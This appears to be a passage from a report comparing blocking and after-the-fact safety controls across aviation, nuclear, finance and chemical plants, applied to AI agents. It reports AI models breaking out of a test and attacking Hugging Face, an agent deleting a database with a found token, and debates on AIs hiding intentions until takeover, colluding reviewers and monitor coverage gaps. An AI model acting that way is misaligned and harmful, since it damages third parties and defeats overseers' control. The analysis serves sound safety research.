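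The computation required is therefore no longer a strong argument against using blocking review, at least for conversations. The figures are weaker evidence for payments, because an honest invoice and a good forgery may contain the same words, whereas a classifier can often recognise a request for dangerous information from its text.

### When people go around the rule

Strict controls can also fail because people bypass them. In *Laissez-Faire Access Control*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2009) discusses the paper "Laissez-Faire File Sharing", which argues that employees who can't share files through the official system will find another way. The alternative usually protects the files less well and leaves a poorer record, so a strict rule can make an organisation less secure. The paper compares such rules to central planning, which people evade when it stops them from getting what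 they need.

Suppose the company holds every payment to a new account until the accountant confirms it, but the accountant leaves at four. An employee with an urgent bill might give the agent their own bank login. The payment then skips the approval step, and the log wrongly shows the employee's name instead of the agent's. Agents can also find ways around a control by themselves. At PocketOS, a coding agent came across an access token and used it to delete the database.

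Schneier gives Wikipedia as an example of a better approach, where almost anyone can edit and others can check the changes. Commenters replied that Wikipedia had restricted editing on a growing number of controversial pages, and that nobody can undo a data leak the way an editor undoes vandalism.

For payments that nobody can reverse, the company should keep the approval step but make it easier to use than to avoid. It could put a second approver on call after four o'clock and have the bank reject any employee login that comes from the agent's software.

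## What is learned from harm that is allowed to happen?

A company adds an approval step for payments to new accounts because it knows that fraudsters send invoices with new bank details. This knowledge often comes from an earlier loss. If a company blocks every risky action, it may never find out which risks were real and may be badly prepared for a danger nobody foresaw.

### Anticipation and resilience

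The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued in *Searching for Safety* (1988) that societies put too much effort into preventing harm. In the chapter *Anticipation Versus Resilience*, he contrasts two strategies. Anticipation means predicting and preventing dangers. Resilience is the capacity to cope with unexpected dangers once they appear, and to learn from them how to recover. A government that bans a risky drug is anticipating harm, while a drug industry that can quickly develop treatments for new diseases makes a society more resilient.

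Wildavsky had made much of the argument in a letter written days after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Many people took the accident as proof that the industry had done too little to remove risk. In *Trial Without Error*, Wildavsky replied by attacking the principle that nobody should try anything new without a guarantee against mistakes. He thought this principle would forbid everything new, and would have forbidden the steam engine, because nobody can know exactly how a new thing will turn out. The first version of a machine is rarely reliable, and later versions are safer because engineers have corrected its faults, so fewer trials leave more faults uncorrected.

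He also thought that too much prevention makes people worse at coping with surprises. People can imagine endless dangers, so guarding against all of them uses up resources they will need when something they didn't imagine happens.

Wildavsky accepts in his letter that leaving everything to resilience would overwhelm people's ability to respond, and he would have guarded against the most likely or most dangerous harms. In the book, he considers resilience inferior to prevention only when people know what will go wrong, when it will happen, how to prevent it and how much prevention is needed, and then act on that knowledge. The forged invoice nearly meets these conditions. The company doesn't know when the next one will arrive, but an approval step is little enough trouble to leave on all the time.

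The sociologist James Short reviewed Wildavsky's book, along with several others, in *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* (1990). Wildavsky had inferred from rising safety that the benefits of new technologies must outweigh their dangers. Short replied that some of the improvement came from governments monitoring public health, the kind of anticipatory work that Wildavsky's policies might have prevented. He also objected that Wildavsky paid little attention to who gets hurt. The people who suffer from an error may not be the ones who chose the trial or who benefit from the lesson.

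Wildavsky argues for trial and error in which people accept small errors to avoid large ones. His argument gives little support to a trial whose first error could be a catastrophe.

### How aviation learns from failure

Airlines fly thousands of aircraft of the same design, so a fault that causes one accident will probably cause others. Investigators, manufacturers and other airlines can still learn from even the worst crash.

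In March 1991, a Boeing 737 rolled over and dived into the ground near Colorado Springs, killing all 25 people aboard. Its flight data recorder had logged only five kinds of data, and the NTSB couldn't establish the cause. In September 1994, another 737 crashed in a similar way near Pittsburgh, killing 132 people. Neither plane's recorder had logged the rudder's position. In June 1996, a third 737 rolled without warning on its way to Richmond, Virginia, but the pilots regained control and landed. Investigators could now interview the crew, test the aircraft and compare its data with the recordings from the crashes.

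Investigators found that a valve in the rudder's control unit could jam so that the rudder moved opposite to the pilots' command. In 1999 the NTSB concluded that this had probably caused the Pittsburgh crash, and it later reached the same conclusion about Colorado Springs. In 2002 the FAA ordered airlines to install a redesigned rudder control system. Investigators have not attributed any later crash to the fault.

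The recorders could not save anyone on the first two flights, but their data helped protect everyone who has flown on a 737 since. That protection might have come sooner if the recorders had logged more data, which the FAA has since required.

Near misses can reveal a fault before anyone dies, if the people involved tell others. In the autumn of 1974, a United Airlines crew misunderstood an approach instruction near Dulles Airport, outside Washington, and narrowly missed a ridge. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach other airlines. Six weeks later, a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the ridge, killing all 92 people aboard.

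Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports of such events from pilots, controllers and other aviation workers. It removes the names before sharing the reports. The FAA usually waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. The waiver gives up a little deterrence in return for information that pilots might otherwise keep to themselves.

Near-miss reports make it more likely that investigators will find a fault before it causes a crash. Suppose a fault causes 50 near misses for every crash, and investigators can find it from a single report. If crews report every near miss, the chance that a crash comes before the first report is 1 in 51, or about 2%. If they report only one in five, there are ten reports for every crash, and the chance rises to 1 in 11, or about 9%. If nobody can survive the fault, there are no near misses to report, so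 the crash always comes first.

Somebody must also act on the reports. The FAA had records of thousands of close encounters near Reagan National Airport before the 2025 collision, but it left the helicopter route open.

### The case against blocking monitors

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models, running with reduced safeguards, had broken out of a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI, the models communicated through unauthorised channels, exploited weaknesses in shared infrastructure, gained internet access and got into other organisations' systems. OpenAI said the models were trying to complete their tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The immediate consequences were limited, and many people called the incident a "warning shot", as Booth (2026) reports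 in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*.

Blocking review could probably have stopped the attack. A contributor to LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI safety, argued later in 2026 that this would have been worse. With blocking, the world might never have learned that the models were misaligned, meaning that they pursued their goals in ways their developers didn't intend. The author illustrated the trade-off with these figures, which they said they had made up:

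| | Blocking on | Blocking off |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of an incident that kills ten people | 0.0001% | 0.01% |
| Chance of discovering the misalignment, if the model could cause such an incident | 10% | 90% |

Suppose developers build 1,000 models and ten of them are misaligned in this way. With these figures, turning off blocking would cause about one more death on average and reveal eight more of the ten misaligned models. If those discoveries led to changes that saved more than one life, leaving blocking off would be better.

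However, the calculation leaves out anything worse than ten deaths. If turning off blocking also gave each model a one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people, the expected deaths for 1,000 models would rise from one to about 1,001. The author would turn on blocking for models with more than a 0.1% chance of taking over the world, and thinks the chance is currently below 0.01%. But if a takeover killed everyone, a 0.1% chance would mean about eight million expected deaths. That threshold is far too high if blocking could remove even a small part of the risk.

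### What people can learn from a blocked attempt

A developer can instead block an attack, log it and study it. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which has urged developers to use blocking monitors, argued before the breach that catching an AI attempting an attack would usually prompt much the same response as catching it afterwards.

If so, the 10% figure is too low. Suppose a developer that investigated its blocked attempts discovered 70% of misaligned models instead. Turning off blocking would then reveal only two more of the ten models, and would still cause one death.

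In some cases, blocking loses almost no information. An accountant who withholds payment on the forged invoice and phones the supplier learns that it was a fraud just as surely as one who pays it. Blocking an AI agent can lose more, because the agent may be stopped before its behaviour looks serious. The LessWrong post describes a breach that escalated gradually: agents explored their test environment, found a bug in a shared software store, communicated with one another and then hacked into other systems. If they had been stopped at the first step, the log might have shown only what looked like curiosity.

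A blocked attempt also puts less pressure on the developer than a breach does. Staff can stop the test without telling anyone outside the company, and people who do hear about it may dismiss it as marketing. After the breach, OpenAI paused its reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks. But a law requiring developers to report serious blocked attempts could create some of the same pressure without a victim.

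The author also worries that blocking during training could teach models to hide their misbehaviour, as other training penalties can, and doubts that developers will reliably keep the monitor's decisions out of the training signal.

Letting harm happen also does not guarantee that anyone learns from it promptly. Axios reports that OpenAI had seen warning signs weeks before the breach, and OpenAI acknowledged that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. OpenAI explains in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first treated the breach mainly as a security problem and only later concluded that the models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. Its investigation also found that training might have reinforced some of the behaviour.

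Other incidents stayed hidden for longer. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns about underreporting and gives two examples that became known after the Hugging Face breach: a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a software distribution service, and a June breach of an Australian government health portal. The 90% figure for the chance of discovery without blocking may therefore be too high.

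The LessWrong author doesn't expect developers to turn off blocking, and proposes a compromise. When a monitor blocks an action, a second program would rate its severity. If the action was serious enough, the agent would continue under human supervision, or in a simulation where another AI model made up the results of its actions. Investigators could then see how far it would have gone. Doing this by hand could take weeks or months for one incident, so developers would have to automate much of the work. The agent might also notice that the simulated results were fake. But the proposal is better than letting an agent attack a real company that never agreed to join the experiment.

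### Would early AI failures resemble a catastrophic one?

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor recommend resilience as the main strategy for AI policy because they think the risks of AI are too hard to identify before people use it. For them, resilience includes preparing for harm, for example by building early warning systems, requiring companies to report incidents and helping defenders to use AI.

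Narayanan and Kapoor also expect ordinary caution to expose misaligned systems early. Suppose somebody tells a robot to get paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible, and it tries to steal them. Its owner would shut it down and have it redesigned long before anyone trusted it with an important decision. A model might deceive its testers, but they regard deception as an engineering problem that advances in AI will also help solve.

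In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan support their case with the history of computer security. Early internet worms did billions of dollars of damage, and teenagers brought down major websites. Companies responded with better software updates, automated testing and rewards for people who reported faults, and governments didn't have to restrict access to computers. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that this transition was painful, and that hospitals, schools and power grids will be at real risk from AI. Some of their proposals are preventive, such as better screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

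Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), believe that this kind of learning will fail when it matters most. In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to the book, they divide AI development into two periods. In the first, called Before, AI is too weak to kill everyone or resist correction, so people can test it and survive their mistakes. In the second, called After, AI could kill everyone if it preferred to. Methods tested only in the first period must work on the first try in the second.

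They compare this to making a co-worker called Bob the mock dictator of a town to find out whether he would be a safe dictator of a country. Bob may behave well in the town because its people can still beat him up or refuse him the job. Once he commands an army, he has options he never had during the test. They also don't think developers could solve the problem by convincing an AI that it had a chance to take over. An AI that falls for fake weapons is less capable than one that can recognise or build real ones, so the test would still differ from the real situation.

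If they are right, the owner of the robot that steals paperclips learns about systems that misbehave even when they gain nothing by it, but not about a system that behaves well until it can gain from misbehaving.

Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, disputes this in the discussion of *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025). He expects many generations of models, each a little more capable and more widely used than the last. If developers fail to align them, he thinks people will see larger and larger failures well before one that could kill everyone. He accepts that people might explain these failures away, but says humanity would then have missed many shots rather than had only one.

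Greenblatt replied with a case in which the failures would stop appearing. Suppose AIs above a capability level *X* can reliably hide their intentions, AIs need a much higher level *Y* to take over, and they are willing to wait for one another. Researchers can then study only the AIs below *X*, but their methods have to work up to *Y*. One of Barak's co-authors added that training against visible misbehaviour could reduce the observed rate to zero, which would look like progress, without fixing the cause.

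Barak also argued that some copies of a model would probably act too early and give the others away. If each of 1,000 copies had an independent 0.5% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one did would be over 99%. But copies of the same model may make the same decision for the same reasons. If they always did, the chance of an early warning would be only 0.5%.

The disagreement therefore depends on whether early failures will be small enough to survive, visible enough to study and similar enough to later ones for the lessons to carry over. Gradual progress makes small failures more likely, but people could still miss them if an AI can hide its intentions. Fixes developed for AIs that misbehave clumsily also might not work on one that waits for a better opportunity.

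The Hugging Face breach is some evidence for Barak's view. In the same 2025 discussion, Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the *AI 2027* scenario, said he didn't expect an AI to scheme against its developer, take over its data centre and cause further trouble before anybody caught it. He added that repeated incidents like this would give people several chances to learn. OpenAI's models came fairly close to this. They compromised shared infrastructure and then attacked another company, but the damage was small and people found out.

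The models may not have resembled the AI that Yudkowsky and Soares fear, because they were trying to pass a test and had no apparent plan to wait until they could seize power. Developers can learn from the breach how to contain such models and how to avoid training them to exploit their surroundings. They learn much less about whether they would notice a model that had a reason to behave well until it could seize power.

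Developers may also have less time to learn than they expect. Korzekwa (2023), in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, warned that an AI could cause serious harm during development and testing, before anyone approved its release. The Hugging Face breach happened during testing. Korzekwa also warned that AI might become able to seek power and conceal its actions with relatively little warning, which might leave few small failures to learn from.

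## How do nuclear, chemical, aviation and financial systems combine the two?

Reactor designers had few small failures to learn from, and they couldn't learn to contain a meltdown by trial and error. They also knew that some of their safeguards would fail, so they placed several one behind another and regularly checked that each still worked. Chemical plants, airlines and stock markets do much the same, though they differ in which harms they block and which they only watch for.

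### Five levels in a nuclear reactor

The IAEA's *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996) divides the protection of a reactor into five levels. If one level fails, the next takes over.

| Level | Aim | Typical means |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prevent faults | Cautious design, good construction, trained staff |
| 2 | Detect faults and bring the reactor back to normal | Automatic limits on power, pressure and temperature, and regular inspections |
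| 3 | Keep an accident from damaging the core | Emergency shutdown and cooling systems |
| 4 | Limit a severe accident and keep radioactive material inside | Improvised water supplies, a strong containment building, filtered vents |
| 5 | Protect people from a release | Sheltering, evacuation, food controls |

The IAEA puts prevention first because a damaged plant is less predictable than an undamaged one, so measures that limit an accident are generally less effective than measures that avoid it. But prevention relies on detection from the second level of defence onwards. Control systems measure pressure and temperature continuously and correct them, and inspectors look for worn parts before they break.

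Whether a control counts as prevention or correction depends on which harm is meant, as it did with the forged invoice. Pumping river water into an overheated reactor may come too late to save the fuel, but it could still prevent a release that would force a town to evacuate.

Nuclear plants divide work between machines and people partly by how quickly a problem develops. Automatic systems handle the start of an accident. In most accidents, staff then have time to work out what has gone wrong and restart failed equipment before the core is damaged. Corrosion is slower still, so plants can leave it to inspectors.

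A large release of radioactive material is too serious to leave to detection and response. The IAEA's *Assessment of Defence in Depth for Nuclear Power Plants* (2024) describes a requirement to "practically eliminate" any chain of events that would lead to one. Designers must make each such chain physically impossible, or show with high confidence that it is extremely unlikely. Governments still prepare evacuation plans in case a release happens anyway.

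### Coded locks and pairs of people

A nuclear weapon has to detonate when the president orders it and never at any other time. Insiders call this the "always/never rule", according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*. Every lock on a weapon makes a detonation without an order less likely, but adds something that could fail when the order comes.

The best-known lock on nuclear weapons is the permissive action link, which blocks arming or launch until somebody enters a code. To guard against accidents, modern weapons also have two switches called stronglinks, which keep electrical energy away from the parts that set off the explosion. One lets energy through only when a person enters a unique signal that the weapon doesn't store. The other typically does so only when sensors detect the expected flight path.

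A hot enough fire could destroy a stronglink, so designers add a weaklink, a part that the weapon needs to detonate and that fails at a lower temperature. The fire therefore disables the weapon before it can destroy the stronglink.

Under the two-person rule, at least two vetted and trained people must be present whenever anyone has access to a nuclear weapon, and each must be able to recognise a wrong action by the other. Each person therefore monitors the other and is close enough to intervene. A 2013 U.S. Air Force instruction also requires a report whenever someone alone has had an opportunity to tamper with a weapon, even if they did nothing, so commanders can find a gap in security before anyone exploits it.

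Under the rule, the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024) bars anyone with "Sigma 14" access from joining a pair that could reach a weapon. Sigma 14 covers information about how somebody might set off a weapon without authority, so the people who know most about bypassing the locks can't handle the weapons.

For work such as assembling and dismantling weapons, the U.S. Department of Energy's *Nuclear Explosive and Weapon Surety Program* (2026) requires two independent measures against every credible chain of events that could lead to an accidental detonation. Ideally, one interrupts the chain as early as practical and the other as late as possible. Staff should remove the hazard if they can, build in a physical safeguard if they can't, and rely on written procedures only where a physical safeguard won't work. The order notes that nobody can guarantee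 the assurance implied by the word "prevent", so it sets its design limits as probabilities, such as a one-in-a-million chance of a premature nuclear detonation in an accident.

Detection still has many uses around nuclear weapons. Sensors alert guards to intruders, supervisors look for signs that a colleague has become unreliable, and engineers regularly examine weapons for ageing parts. But the weapons have locks to prevent an unauthorised detonation, because no response could undo it.

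### Hard and soft limits in aircraft

Large airliners carry a collision avoidance system that tracks nearby aircraft by their radio signals. It first warns the pilots of traffic. If two aircraft keep converging, it tells one crew to climb and the other to descend, usually 15 to 35 seconds before they would be closest. On most aircraft, the pilots must fly the manoeuvre themselves, so the system is a detective control with a very fast response.

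An airliner's collision-avoidance system withholds instructions to climb or descend near the ground, where following them could be dangerous. For this reason, in the 2025 collision near Washington, the system gave the airliner's crew only a traffic warning, about 20 seconds before impact.

Flight envelope protection is closer to prevention than detection. On Airbus models since the A320, which entered service in 1988, the pilot's stick sends signals to computers that control the wings and tail. In normal operation, the computers won't raise the nose far enough to stall the aircraft, however hard the pilot pulls. On the Boeing 777, the controls get heavier as the aircraft approaches a limit, but a pilot who keeps pulling can exceed it. Boeing's design protects less well against a panicking pilot, but it leaves the pilot more freedom to respond to an emergency that the designers didn't foresee.

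Stalls and collisions can kill everyone aboard within a minute, so aircraft have automatic protection against them. Metal fatigue develops much more slowly, so airlines rely on inspections. Engineers estimate how long a crack takes to grow from the smallest size an inspector can find to a size that could break the part. They often schedule inspections at half that interval, which gives inspectors about two chances to find the crack. For pilots' mistakes that cause no damage, airlines mostly rely on flight recorders and confidential reports.

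### Blocked orders and watched traders

Stock markets guard against some errors because an order can execute in a fraction of a second. The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, the rule Knight Capital broke, in 2010. As set out in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), it requires brokers to have controls designed to reject an order before it reaches the market if the order:

- would exceed a customer's or the broker's credit or capital limit
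- has an unreasonable price or size, or looks like a duplicate
- involves shares that the customer may not trade.

With limited exceptions, the broker must control these checks itself, so a customer can't raise its own limit. The same rule adds monitoring to these preventive checks by requiring the broker to send reports of completed trades to its surveillance staff immediately. The broker must also review the controls at least once a year and have its chief executive certify them.

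Some brokers still fail to set limits or set unreasonable ones, according to the *Market Access Rule* guidance from FINRA, the body that supervises US brokers.

An error at Citigroup in London in May 2022 shows the difference between a warning and a block. A trader who meant to sell $58 million of shares created an order for $444 billion. According to Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, the bank's controls blocked $255 billion of it, but the trader dismissed a pop-up warning about the rest. A program then sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order. The regulator criticised the bank for lacking a hard block that would have rejected the whole order.

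Exchanges can also halt trading, which works like the hold on outgoing transfers in the data theft example. On four days in March 2020, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 triggered a 15-minute halt in US share trading. Even a short pause can be useful when computers do most of the trading. During the flash crash of May 2010, an automatic five-second pause in one futures market gave buyers time to return, and prices began to recover.

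Financial markets rely on surveillance rather than prevention to deal with insider trading and most manipulation. An insider's order looks like anyone else's and is illegal only because of what the insider knew. Spoofing means misleading other traders by placing orders one intends to cancel. It can be detected only as a pattern, because honest traders also cancel orders all the time. Investigations can be slow. US prosecutors charged a London trader in 2015 with contributing to the 2010 flash crash.

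### Layers of protection in a chemical plant

Suppose a chemical company fills a tank automatically, and a stuck valve could make it overflow and start a fire. Lundteigen and Rausand use a similar tank in *Calculation of PFD using RBD* to explain safety instrumented systems. Such a system has its own sensor, computer and valve, and stays idle until the tank gets too full. The international standard IEC 61511, which covers these systems in the process industries, grades them by how often they fail when needed. Systems in the lowest grade may fail up to one time in 10, those in the next up to one in 100, and those in the third up to one in 1,000.

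To decide which grade it needs, the company can use layers-of-protection analysis. It multiplies how often dangerous events happen by the chance that each layer fails:

accident rate = rate of dangerous events × chance layer 1 fails × chance layer 2 fails

Suppose the filling control fails dangerously once in 10 years. An alarm then sounds, and in 1 case in 10 the operator fails to close the valve in time. The safety system, which automatically closes a different valve, fails in 1 case in 100. The accident rate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 a year, or one accident per 10,000 years.

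The alarm is a detective control, but it counts as a layer because the operator can still act on it before the tank overflows. A log that somebody reads the next day does not count. If the company follows the method properly, neither does an operator whose response has never been tested. In *Key Issues after 30 Years of Implementing LOPA*, Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026) insist on such tests but find that most of the companies they deal with have no programme for them. Bridges and Dowell helped invent the method in the 1990s.

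### One cause, several failures

Multiplying the layers' failure probabilities works only if the layers fail independently. Suppose the alarm and the safety system share a power supply, which has a 0.002 chance of being down when the tank overfills. The probability that both layers fail is then about 0.002 + 0.001 = 0.003. The accident rate triples to one per 3,300 years, although each layer looks almost as reliable as before.

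A third layer may not help much if it draws on the same power supply. If the new layer fails one time in 10, the company can expect an accident every 4,800 years with the shared supply, or every 33,000 years if the layer has its own battery.

In a common-cause failure, a single cause disables several copies of a part. The simplest way to estimate the risk is to assume that a fixed share of all failures, called beta, disables every copy at once. Lundteigen and Rausand apply this to a group of three sensors that works as long as any two of them do. With one dangerous failure per million hours for each sensor, annual tests and a beta of 10%, common causes account for about 87% of the group's chance of failing on demand, because the sensors rarely fail at the same time by coincidence.

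In its 1996 report, the IAEA warned that a fire, flood or earthquake could both cause an accident and disable the means of coping with it. This happened at Fukushima in March 2011. An earthquake cut the plant off from the power grid, the tsunami that followed flooded most of its backup generators, and three reactors melted down.

A common cause can also be a person. Many relief valves, which let gas escape before a vessel bursts, have a second valve beside them that workers close during maintenance. Several companies found that the relief valve itself failed between one time in 1,000 and one in 50, but that the second valve had been left closed between one time in 100 and one in 25, even when it was tagged as sealed open. Bridges and colleagues report that an industry committee therefore decided to assume that such a relief valve fails one time in 10 until audits show that the site does better.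 If the company's second layer were such a relief valve, the same calculation would give one accident per 1,000 years instead of one per 10,000.

Companies also claim that layers are independent when they aren't. Bridges and colleagues have seen engineers count one safety system, with two sensors, two valves and a single computer, as two systems. This lowers the calculated risk, but both "systems" still fail if the computer fails. For the same reason, Bridges and colleagues don't let a company count the same shift of operators twice.

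### Finding the broken guard

A safety system that goes years without an emergency may break without anyone noticing, because the plant can run normally with a stuck relief valve or a corroded sensor. HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, explains that the chance of such a hidden failure keeps growing until the system is tested.

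If a guard fails at a rate of *λ* per year and somebody tests it every *T* years, the chance that it has broken is close to zero just after a test and about *λ* × *T* just before the next one. The average is halfway between:

average chance of failing on demand ≈ *λ* × *T* / 2

A guard that fails an average of 0.02 times a year has about a 1% chance of failing when needed if engineers test it annually, and about 5% if they test it every five years. If nobody ever tests it, it has about an even chance of being broken after 35 years.

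The safety system on the tank could be a guard of this kind. With annual tests, the company can expect one overflow every 10,000 years. If a manager saves money by testing every five years, the company can expect one every 2,000 years. The guard is the same, but overflows are more frequent because its faults go undetected for longer.

The timing of tests also matters when there are two guards. If the company tests both on the same day each year, the chance that neither works is about (*λ* × *T*)² / 3, or 1 in 7,500, because both are most likely to be broken just before the next test. If it tests them six months apart, the chance falls to about 1 in 12,000.

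These figures hold only if tests find every fault, and HSE warns that they don't always. For example, engineers can't test some explosion suppression canisters without destroying them, and some tests would expose workers to toxic material. If annual tests can find only 90% of a guard's faults and the rest stay hidden for its 20-year life, its average chance of failing on demand is about 3% instead of 1%.

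A company also has to decide what to do while it repairs the fault. Lundteigen and Rausand consider a pair of guards, either of which can stop an accident. If the plant keeps running with both switched off during a month-long repair, these repairs add 57 times as much to the chance of failure as undiscovered faults do. If engineers isolate the broken guard and leave the other on, repairs add about 1.4 times as much as undiscovered faults. Shutting down the plant removes the risk from repairs but stops production.

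The Buncefield fuel depot in England had most of these problems in December 2005. A gauge stuck while petrol was flowing into a tank, and the control room alarms didn't sound because they relied on the same gauge. A separate switch should have stopped the flow, but it didn't operate because the people who fitted it hadn't understood that it needed a padlock to hold its test lever in the working position. The tank overflowed and the vapour exploded, injuring 43 people.

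The gauge had stuck 14 times in the previous few months, so the site had plenty of warning. Bridges and colleagues would count each of those faults as a near miss, along with any event that only the last one or two layers of protection stopped. They think a healthy plant should report 20 to 100 near misses for every loss, but estimate that the industry reports about two. A company that doesn't record these events can't know whether its safeguard fails only one time in 100.

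### Do more safeguards make accidents more likely?

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, however careful people are. Complexity means that small faults can combine in ways nobody foresaw, and tight coupling means that trouble spreads before anyone understands it. Perrow thought extra safeguards could make the problem worse because each one adds parts that can interact with the others.

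Late in the construction of the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit, the builders added zirconium plates as a safety measure in case the fuel melted. In 1966, one of the plates came loose and blocked the flow of coolant, and some of the fuel melted.

Safeguards can also conflict. In July 2002, a Russian airliner and a cargo plane approached each other over Überlingen in southern Germany. A controller told the Russian crew to descend. Moments later, their collision avoidance system issued a command to climb, while the cargo plane's system issued a command to descend. The Russian crew followed the controller, so both aircraft descended and collided, killing 71 people. Either safeguard alone might have prevented the collision. International rules now make clear that pilots should follow the system rather than the controller.

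The political scientist Scott Sagan tested Perrow's ideas on American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). The weapons' safety record had looked excellent, but Sagan found many close calls unknown to the public. In one case, the US Air Force kept a bomber flying near its radar station at Thule in Greenland, so that the crew could report whether a loss of contact with the station meant an attack or a fault. In January 1968, the bomber crashed a few miles from the station with four hydrogen bombs aboard. The conventional explosives in the bombs went off, but there was no nuclear explosion. A nuclear explosion might have led commanders to believe there had been an attack, which is the kind of mistake the bomber was there to prevent.

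Sagan later described three ways in which adding backups can backfire:

- **Shared failures.** A backup may introduce a fault that disables the whole system. More guards at a nuclear site also mean more people who could help a thief. If each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing so, the chance that at least one would is about 1% with ten guards and 5% with 50.
- **Shirking.** People may check less carefully when they think somebody else will check too. In August 2007, US Air Force crews loaded six nuclear-armed missiles onto a bomber by mistake and flew them across the country. Several teams had failed to carry out checks that would have revealed the warheads.
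- **Overconfidence.** People may take more risks because they trust the backup. If a plant adds a layer that fails one time in 10, but its managers then let dangerous events happen ten times as often, the accident rate stays the same.

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin at the University of California, Berkeley, were more hopeful. They studied organisations that did dangerous work with very few accidents, including aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power plant. These "high-reliability organisations" trained constantly, put safety ahead of output and encouraged people to report mistakes. They also relied on backups, including people who checked one another's work. On a carrier, even a junior sailor who saw a problem on the deck could stop a landing.

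Sagan objected that organisations often hide their near misses, so a good record may partly reflect luck and secrecy. La Porte replied that the Berkeley group had described how some organisations keep accidents rare, but had not claimed that anyone could rule them out.

The two views are hard to test against each other, because Perrow's supporters can treat any accident as a normal one and his critics can blame it on poor management. But commercial aviation is hard to reconcile with the idea that extra safeguards generally make systems less safe. Airliners are complex and tightly coupled, and their makers have added safeguards for decades, yet the rate of fatal accidents per flight is far lower than in the 1970s. Perrow and Sagan are more convincing about particular safeguards. Before adding one, a company should ask what it shares with existing safeguards, what new faults it could cause,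 and who might work less carefully because of it.

### What carries over to AI agents

A company can test a software guard far more often than a relief valve. It could send its payment agent a simulated forged invoice every day and check that the approval step holds the payment. If the approval step broke, the company would usually find out within a day. It could also treat every real payment that the step blocks as a near miss and investigate why the agent tried to make it.

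These tests could give the company better statistics than most chemical plants have. If an AI reviewer catches all 300 forged invoices in a test, the company can be about 95% confident that the reviewer misses fewer than 1% of similar ones. Showing that it misses fewer than one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 tests without a miss, which is feasible for software. But the result applies only to forgeries like those in the tests, and it goes out of date when the company switches to a new model.

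The test interval formula also assumes that dangerous events happen at random, regardless of whether the safety system is working. An attacker or a scheming AI agent, unlike an overflowing tank, might wait for the system to break. Suppose dangerous events happen once in ten years, and the safety system fails 0.02 times a year and is tested annually. If the events are random, one gets past the system every 1,000 years on average. If an attacker can tell when the system has broken and strikes at once, an attack gets past it every 50 years on average.

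With monthly tests, the company could expect a random event to get through only once in 12,000 years, but it could still expect an attacker to get through once in 50 years. Frequent tests do help against an attacker who needs longer than the test interval to notice and exploit the fault.

A better defence, modelled on the weaklink, would be to make the dangerous action depend on the safeguard. The company could ask its bank to reject any payment from the agent that lacks a fresh code from the approval step. If that step stopped working, the payments would stop too, so an attacker would gain nothing by waiting for it to break. However, honest suppliers would have to wait for their money until somebody fixed it.

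Common-cause failure may be a bigger problem for AI than for chemical plants. An AI reviewer, like a second employee who approves a payment, helps only if it doesn't repeat the first one's mistakes. If the reviewer is another copy of the agent's model and reads the same email, it might miss nearly every forgery that the agent missed.

A reviewer from another developer might do better, but it could still share weaknesses with the agent if both models learned from similar data. The hidden text in the forged invoice could also be a common cause of failure, since it is written for any AI system that reads it. The company could give the reviewer only the payment details and a list of known accounts, so the attacker's text never reaches it. A spending limit at the bank is even more independent because it doesn't use a language model.

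The two-person rule is a useful precedent because it was designed for the possibility that one member of a pair is disloyal. A pair of AI models offers less protection if they could cooperate against the company, or if one could pass instructions to the other. The ban on people with Sigma 14 access would also be hard to copy. A company can keep its monitor's code and past alerts from the agent, but the agent may already know a good deal about how such monitors work from training on published research.

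## How do AI developers and laws combine the two today?

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic let most of their internal agents' actions run and review them afterwards. They also block some actions before they run, and some of their monitors can pause an agent partway through a task. Laws in Europe and the United States likewise rely more on records and reports than on blocking particular actions.

### What developers publish

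In March 2026, OpenAI said it monitored 99.9% of the traffic from its internal coding agents. Another model, then GPT-5.4 Thinking, read everything an agent saw and did, including its chain of thought, and people received the more serious cases within 30 minutes. The other 0.1% came mainly from custom or local set-ups the system didn't yet cover. As with McCann's coverage figures, the risk from that 0.1% depends on whether agents are more likely to misbehave there than elsewhere.

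By August, OpenAI had also set a deadline for acting on the most serious alerts. It aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system flagging something concerning. If an agent has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

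This rule makes stopping the default when staff are unsure, whereas at Knight Capital the trading continued while staff tried to find the cause. But the rule still depends on somebody answering the page. In September, OpenAI told two members of Congress that it was developing "automated shutdown capabilities" (Bensinger, 2026, *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet*).

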